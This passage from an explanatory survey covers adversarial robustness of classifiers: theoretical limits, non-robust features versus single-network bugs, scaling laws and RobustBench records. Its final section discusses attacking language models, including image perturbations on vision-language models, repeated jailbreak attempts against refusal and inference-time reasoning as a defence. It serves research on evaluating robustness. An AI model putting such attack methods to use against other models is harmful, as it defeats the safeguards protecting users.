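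The theorem concerns statistical query algorithms, which have no access to individual examples and receive only estimates, of limited precision, of averages over the data distribution. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, because each step uses an average of gradients. The theorem requires no unproven assumption, but it does not cover algorithms outside this model. Parity functions, for example, are hard to learn with statistical queries but easy to learn by solving linear equations. In a follow-up paper, the same researchers replaced the restriction on algorithms with a cryptographic assumption.

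The hypercube example of Prach and Lampert can illustrate the cryptographic version. An attacker can erase the one coordinate that reveals the label, so a robust classifier has to compute an arbitrary function φ of the remaining coordinates. Suppose 128 coordinates remain and φ is a pseudorandom function with a secret 128-bit key. Anyone with the key can compute φ quickly. If the cryptographic assumption is correct, then without the key no fast algorithm can distinguish φ's outputs from coin flips.

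There are only 2^128 possible keys. A key whose function is wrong on more than 1% of inputs agrees with n random examples with probability at most 0.99ⁿ. With about 9,300 examples, there is a 99% chance that no such key fits the data, so any key that fits gives a robust error of at most 1%. But finding one may require trying too many keys to be practical. A fast learner with robust accuracy clearly above 50% would predict φ on new inputs, which the assumption rules out.

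VC theory places no limit on a learner's running time, so this problem counts as easy under it. Human vision shows that a robust classifier for photographs can run quickly, as φ does for anyone who has the key, but it does not show that an algorithm can learn one quickly from labelled pictures. However, there is little sign that photographs contain anything like a key, since the certified accuracy of Prach and Lampert's networks on CIFAR-10 rose steadily with the amount of training data.

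### Features that an attacker can change

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they learn non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. The weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues are examples, and Ilyas and colleagues aimed to show that real pictures contain such features too.

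Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the main experiment on CIFAR-10. They altered each training picture slightly so that a trained network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the altered picture with that label. To a person, nearly every picture in the new collection is mislabelled (a frog might be labelled "ship"). The researchers then trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures.

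With wrong labels chosen at random, the new network classified 62.0% of test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second version, each label was replaced with the next one in a fixed order. A network that relied only on the features people see would have learned to answer with the next label and got every test picture wrong, but the new network classified 33.4% correctly. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary pictures.

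Non-robust features lower the standard error, so a learner that minimizes standard error should use them. A VC bound on standard error does not measure whether these features remain predictive under attack. Because networks trained on similar data learn the same features, one altered image can fool several networks.

### Attacks that work on only one network

Some adversarial examples do not fit this explanation. Crawford and colleagues call them adversarial bugs and describe them as blind spots of one particular set of weights, similar to the improbable pockets in the older account. To identify them, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. They measured how much an alteration changed the average output of these four networks, relative to the typical difference in output between real pictures of the two classes. A value near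 0 means that the alteration hardly changed the average output, and a value of 1 means that it changed the output as much as a real change of class typically would.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with values below 0.10 counted as bugs. The attacker had to produce a chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label, so the accuracies are not comparable with those on RobustBench.

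| r | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Ordinary training: bugs among successful attacks | Adversarial training: accuracy under attack | Adversarial training: bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
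| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Most of the weakest successful attacks on the ordinary network are bugs, but almost none are at the usual budget of 8/255. Bugs may still exist at that budget, because an attack that follows the gradient could find the features first and miss them. Bugs still make up more than a third of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network at 8/255.

The measure assumes that whatever fools all the networks is a property of the data, but networks with the same architecture could also share a weakness unrelated to the data. Two further tests still support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with alterations designed not to affect the other networks, and test accuracy fell from 62.0% to 11.3% with random labels and from 33.4% to 7.8% with shifted ones. These alterations therefore contained almost nothing useful for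 classifying ordinary pictures. They were also fragile. After a random flip, crop, rotation or colour change, the attacked network gave the correct label again for 85.7% of these pictures, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time.

The two weaknesses respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a model to reach weights that can be changed slightly without raising the loss much. It raised accuracy at r = 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and reduced the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%, but accuracy at 5/255 was only 0.7%. The average change per pixel needed to alter the features was about 3/255 with or without this method, and 13/255 after adversarial training.

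Removing non-robust features from the training pictures has worked less well. Crawford and colleagues followed Ilyas and colleagues in building a collection of pictures meant to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained on this collection in the ordinary way reached 42.2% accuracy at r = 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. Fewer than a tenth of the successful attacks at 8/255 were bugs, so the network had evidently still found non-robust features in the new pictures.

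## Theoretical limits compared with trained and deployed models

Applying any of these theorems to a particular network requires knowing quantities such as the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, the amount of label noise or the shape of the data distribution. Most of these are unknown for a large image classifier. The most precise forecasts of robust accuracy come instead from curves fitted to many training runs.

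### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted such a curve for CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255. They trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures. They measured the quality of the pictures by the Fréchet inception distance F, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is 0 if they match. Their best generator had F = 1.65. For a network with p parameters and n training pictures, the fitted loss is

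loss = 6.69/p^0.24 + B/n^0.23 + E,

where B = 9.89 × (1 + F)^(−0.28) and E = 0.48 × (1 + F)^0.16. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows, but E remains however large both become. The loss combines performance on attacked and unaltered test pictures. A second fit converts it into robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger network, with 366 million parameters, on 500 million images, 300 million of them unique. The three terms come to about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives a predicted robust accuracy of 73.6% under a 40-step PGD attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, is usually about one percentage point lower. The network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record at the time, so the prediction was correct to within about one percentage point.

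Training takes about 7,822 × p × n arithmetic operations, so the formula also gives the best split of a computing budget between p and n. The table applies the formula to several cases, using the published constants.

| Case | Parameters | Training pictures | F | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record network | 366 million | 500 million | 1.65 | 73.6% |
| Same computation, perfect pictures | 134 million | 1.4 billion | 0 | 78.3% |
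| 10^30 operations, perfect pictures | 2.9 trillion | 45 trillion | 0 | 88.7% |
| No limit on size or data, best generator | unlimited | unlimited | 1.65 | 83.7% |
| No limit on size or data, perfect pictures | unlimited | unlimited | 0 | 89.8% |

Each tenfold increase in computation closes only about a quarter of the remaining distance to the plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading processors. That is about 700 million times the computation used to set the record.

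Gains from more data are slow. Halving the second term of the formula takes about 20 times as many images, while halving a VC bound takes two to four times as many. The VC bounds, however, are vacuous for networks of this size.

### How firm the predicted plateau is

The plateau partly reflects the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law, which has no constant term and so no plateau. For one of their better generators and 10^25 operations, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50, or about 88% robust accuracy. The formula with a constant term predicts a loss of 0.61, or about 80% robust accuracy, and under it the loss can never fall below 0.56 with pictures from that generator. A third formula, which treats picture quality differently, puts the plateau for perfect pictures at about 87% instead of 90%.

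All three describe the measured networks well, but they disagree at budgets thousands of times larger than anyone has used. The evidence for slow near-term progress is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a limit at 90%.

### People also mislabel attacked pictures

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, labelled the 2,629 test pictures that the record network got wrong under AutoAttack. The people got about 64% of them right. Assuming they would also get the other 7,371 pictures right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

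The human figure is only a rough estimate. The same people were about 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions of these pictures, which implies that roughly a third of their mistakes had nothing to do with the attack. But the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy further.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because fewer than two of the four participants labelled them correctly and none did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for humans rises to 96.46%.

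These results matter for the constant-in-the-ball definition, which assumes that an alteration within the ball never changes the right answer. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, this assumption seems to fail for about 7% of test images when the attacker targets a very robust network. Attacks on weaker networks may produce fewer such images, since they can fool the network without changing what the image shows.

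However, a network could score higher than people on this benchmark. Under this definition, the right answer for an altered horse is still "horse", even if people now see a dog. The measured distances between CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels are large enough to allow a classifier that gives this answer at r = 8/255. The agreement between the predicted plateau and the human estimate may therefore be partly a coincidence.

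### The best current results

RobustBench still ranked the 73.71% network first on CIFAR-10 in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gave it the same rank in June. Bunzel lists a higher but outdated figure of 75.28% for MeanSparse, which adds an operator to the record network to suppress small variations in its features. Under an attack that accounts for the operator, the accuracy is 73.10%, slightly below that of the record network without it. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench reports that the same method's accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

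Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) appear to have the highest published CIFAR-10 result, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
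|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Vision transformer, 2025 | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | First on RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | First on RobustBench, according to Bunzel | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The transformers depended heavily on generated training images. In shorter runs with a smaller model, accuracy under PGD attack rose from 56.9% with only real images to 73.8% when 90% of the images were generated.

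So far, the forecast of slow progress has held. The best figure has risen by only 1.3 points since 2024, and that gain required a new architecture, which the scaling law did not cover. But this is weak evidence for the forecast, because few groups may have tried to improve the figure. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The plateau remains untested, since the best network is about 15 points below it.

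On ImageNet, more computation has brought larger gains. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion pictures from the web. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy at r = 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. To limit computation, they did most of the training on small pictures with a one-step attack, then finished with a short phase on full-size pictures with a three-step attack. In tests with a smaller model, shrinking the pictures in the first phase cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points. The ImageNet result can't be compared directly with the CIFAR-10 forecast, because r is half as large and the pictures are much bigger.

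### The cost in standard accuracy

Bunzel compared the 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models' standard accuracy was lower by

- 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255;
- 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5;
- 17.5 points on CIFAR-100;
- 8.5 points on ImageNet.

About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because no published figure exists for the exact one. If only exact matches are counted, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points and the other losses change by about half a point or less. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

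These averages include models from 2018 onwards, and the loss of accuracy from making models robust has shrunk since then. The transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues is more accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures than the undefended network on RobustBench, which reaches 94.78%. But it is still almost four points behind the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5%. If accuracy and robustness conflict on these pictures for the reason Tsipras and colleagues described, the conflict must be weaker than the early results suggested.

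### More data without adversarial training

Most deployed vision models have had no adversarial training, so it matters whether ordinary training on more data makes them robust. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. Without using information about the models, they altered ImageNet pictures with random noise, geometric masks, inserted objects, corruptions and changes of artistic style. They then measured how often an alteration made a correct answer wrong.

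On their fitted line, this rate falls by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data, from about 36% at 1.2 million pictures to 23% at 22 billion. In a separate fit against model size, it falls by 13.4 points per tenfold increase. Larger models were usually trained on more data, so neither figure separates the effect of data from that of model size.

The line also predicts individual models' failure rates poorly. The largest version of DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels, was the most robust model. It failed on 10.3% of the altered pictures, although the line predicts about 30% for the size of its training set. Models trained on 155 times as much data did slightly worse. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute the difference largely to careful selection of the training pictures.

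These rates measure how often models fail on unusual pictures. They are not robust errors in the sense of the theorems because, although the alterations can be large and obvious, nobody searched for the worst one for each model. A model with a low failure rate here may still have zero robust accuracy at r = 8/255.

### What each theory predicts for one network

The table applies the main results to the CIFAR-10 network with 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy, which means a robust error of 26.3%.

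| Result | What one must know to apply it | Prediction | Compared with the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC rates for robust learning | The VC dimension and the lowest robust error in the class | Robust error below 4,400% | True but useless |
| No-free-lunch hypercube | Whether the labels follow a learnable rule once an attacker has erased the weak features | Chance-level accuracy if they don't | Accuracy is far above chance, so some rule exists |
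| Two Gaussian classes | The distance between the classes and the noise | Robustness needs more data than accuracy | Right direction, but no figure for photographs |
| Conflict between accuracy and robustness | How often the robust features agree with the label | Robust accuracy of at most 15% if they agree 70% of the time, and no limit at 95% | Compatible only with agreement of 92% or more |
| Concentration of measure | How fast error sets expand in the real distribution | A lower limit on robust error of at most about 6%, for a standard error of 5% | Leaves about 20 points unexplained |
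| Optimal transport | How far the true classes overlap under attack | A lower limit of 0% on the sampled pictures | Leaves all 26.3 points unexplained |
| Law of robustness | The label noise, the concentration of the inputs and the size of the weights | A minimum steepness for models that fit noise | Gives no accuracy to compare |
| Fitted scaling law | The results of many training runs | Robust accuracy of 73.6% under PGD | 73.71% under AutoAttack |

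The VC figure relies on assumptions that favor the theory: the VC dimension is only as large as the number of parameters, all 500 million pictures are independent examples, and the class contains a perfect robust classifier. Even so, with d = 366 million, the bound 60d/n is about 44.

None of the observations contradicts a theorem whose assumptions hold. Most of the predictions are too loose for observations to contradict, or depend on a quantity that nobody has measured. The fitted law is far more accurate, but it doesn't explain why its exponents have the values they do, and it applies only to one dataset, one budget and one family of networks.

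### What a test set can guarantee

Classical statistics gives a much tighter guarantee if the network is already trained and someone can prove which test inputs are safe. Take m fresh inputs from P, and let c be the network's true certified accuracy and ĉ its certified accuracy on these inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1,

Pr [ |ĉ − c| > t ] ≤ 2 × exp(−2mt²).

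Setting the right side to 5% and m to 10,000 gives t = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, so the measured figure is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters, the VC dimension or the training method. Wang and colleagues measured their ImageNet record on 5,000 inputs, which gives a margin of 1.9 points.

The calculation assumes that the network is fixed before anyone looks at the test inputs. Bunzel's CIFAR-10 list has 98 networks. If all 98 were fixed in advance, covering them at once would mean replacing 40 by 98 × 40 inside the logarithm, which increases the margin to 2.0 points. For a million networks it would be 3.0 points. But researchers have used the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures for years and have designed new methods using earlier results, so the networks are not strictly independent of the test set.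 The calculation doesn't cover this reuse.

One small network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy on the test images lies between these two numbers. If the test images can be treated as a fresh sample, its robust accuracy on new images lies between 30.9% and 34.0% with 95% confidence. These ranges are unusually narrow, but the network's standard accuracy is only 44.73%.

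Without proofs, the interval covers only the accuracy under one attack, which is an upper limit on robust accuracy. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, with an interval of 73.9% to 76.6%. A later attack lowered its accuracy on the same pictures to 73.10%, below the interval. Another RobustBench entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Using more test pictures would not have revealed either overestimate.

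### When the inputs or the attack change

The guarantee also holds only for P, the distribution that produced the test inputs. If a tenth of the inputs in use come from another distribution, certified accuracy could fall to nine tenths of its value on P, because the network might fail on all of those inputs. If all the inputs come from another distribution, the test provides no guarantee.

A certificate also covers only the perturbation set it was proved for, so a proof for r = 8/255 does not extend to small rotations. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy was below chance.

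Robustness sometimes carries over to changes a model was not trained on, but this has to be measured case by case. Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet model only against changes with a per-pixel limit, yet it also improved on the previous records for two other distance measures by about 13 and 14 points. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on pictures with geometric masks, and the networks learned to cope with masks of a new shape but not with masks in new colours.

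### Language models and the missing perturbation set

Many language models also accept pictures. The definitions for image classifiers apply to these inputs with little change, and a radius still defines U(x). *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) used PGD to alter the pictures that accompany questions and measured how many answers from two open models became wrong. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger radii.

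Text has no agreed counterpart to the radius. The number of changed words is a poor measure, because adding "not" can reverse the right answer, while a complete rewording may leave it the same. One could define U(x) as all texts with the same meaning as x, but then someone has to decide which texts those are. In tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the attacker may write any text and need not start from an ordinary input.

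The VC rates for robust learning assume that someone has specified the perturbation set and that the learner can check every text in it. These assumptions are a bigger obstacle than the set's size. An attacker who can add 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^100 options, but the rates hold even for infinite sets.

The theoretical results assume a classifier with two labels and a fixed output for each input. A language model writes open-ended replies, so a person or another model has to judge whether a reply is acceptable. It also usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same attack prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so a low average success rate can coexist with a high risk from a persistent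 attacker.

Experimenters can still fix a list of requests, an attack method and a judge, then measure the attack's success rate. With 10,000 independent requests, the 1.4-point margin applies to that rate. Like accuracy under AutoAttack, the result doesn't show how often a better attack would succeed.

Zimmerli and colleagues cite research that found larger language models are not consistently more robust. For a model of fixed size, extra computation currently helps the attacker more than the defender. Larger models benefit more from defensive training, however, so the balance might shift as models grow.

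Computation at the time of use can also affect robustness. Zaremba and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero without any adversarial training for those tasks, although some attacks remained effective. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but only when the attacker could not access the reasoning. When the intermediate steps were exposed, longer reasoning made the models less robust because it produced more text in which something could go wrong. Whether extra computation helps therefore depends on which outputs count as failures, which is another choice that whoever applies the theorems has to make.
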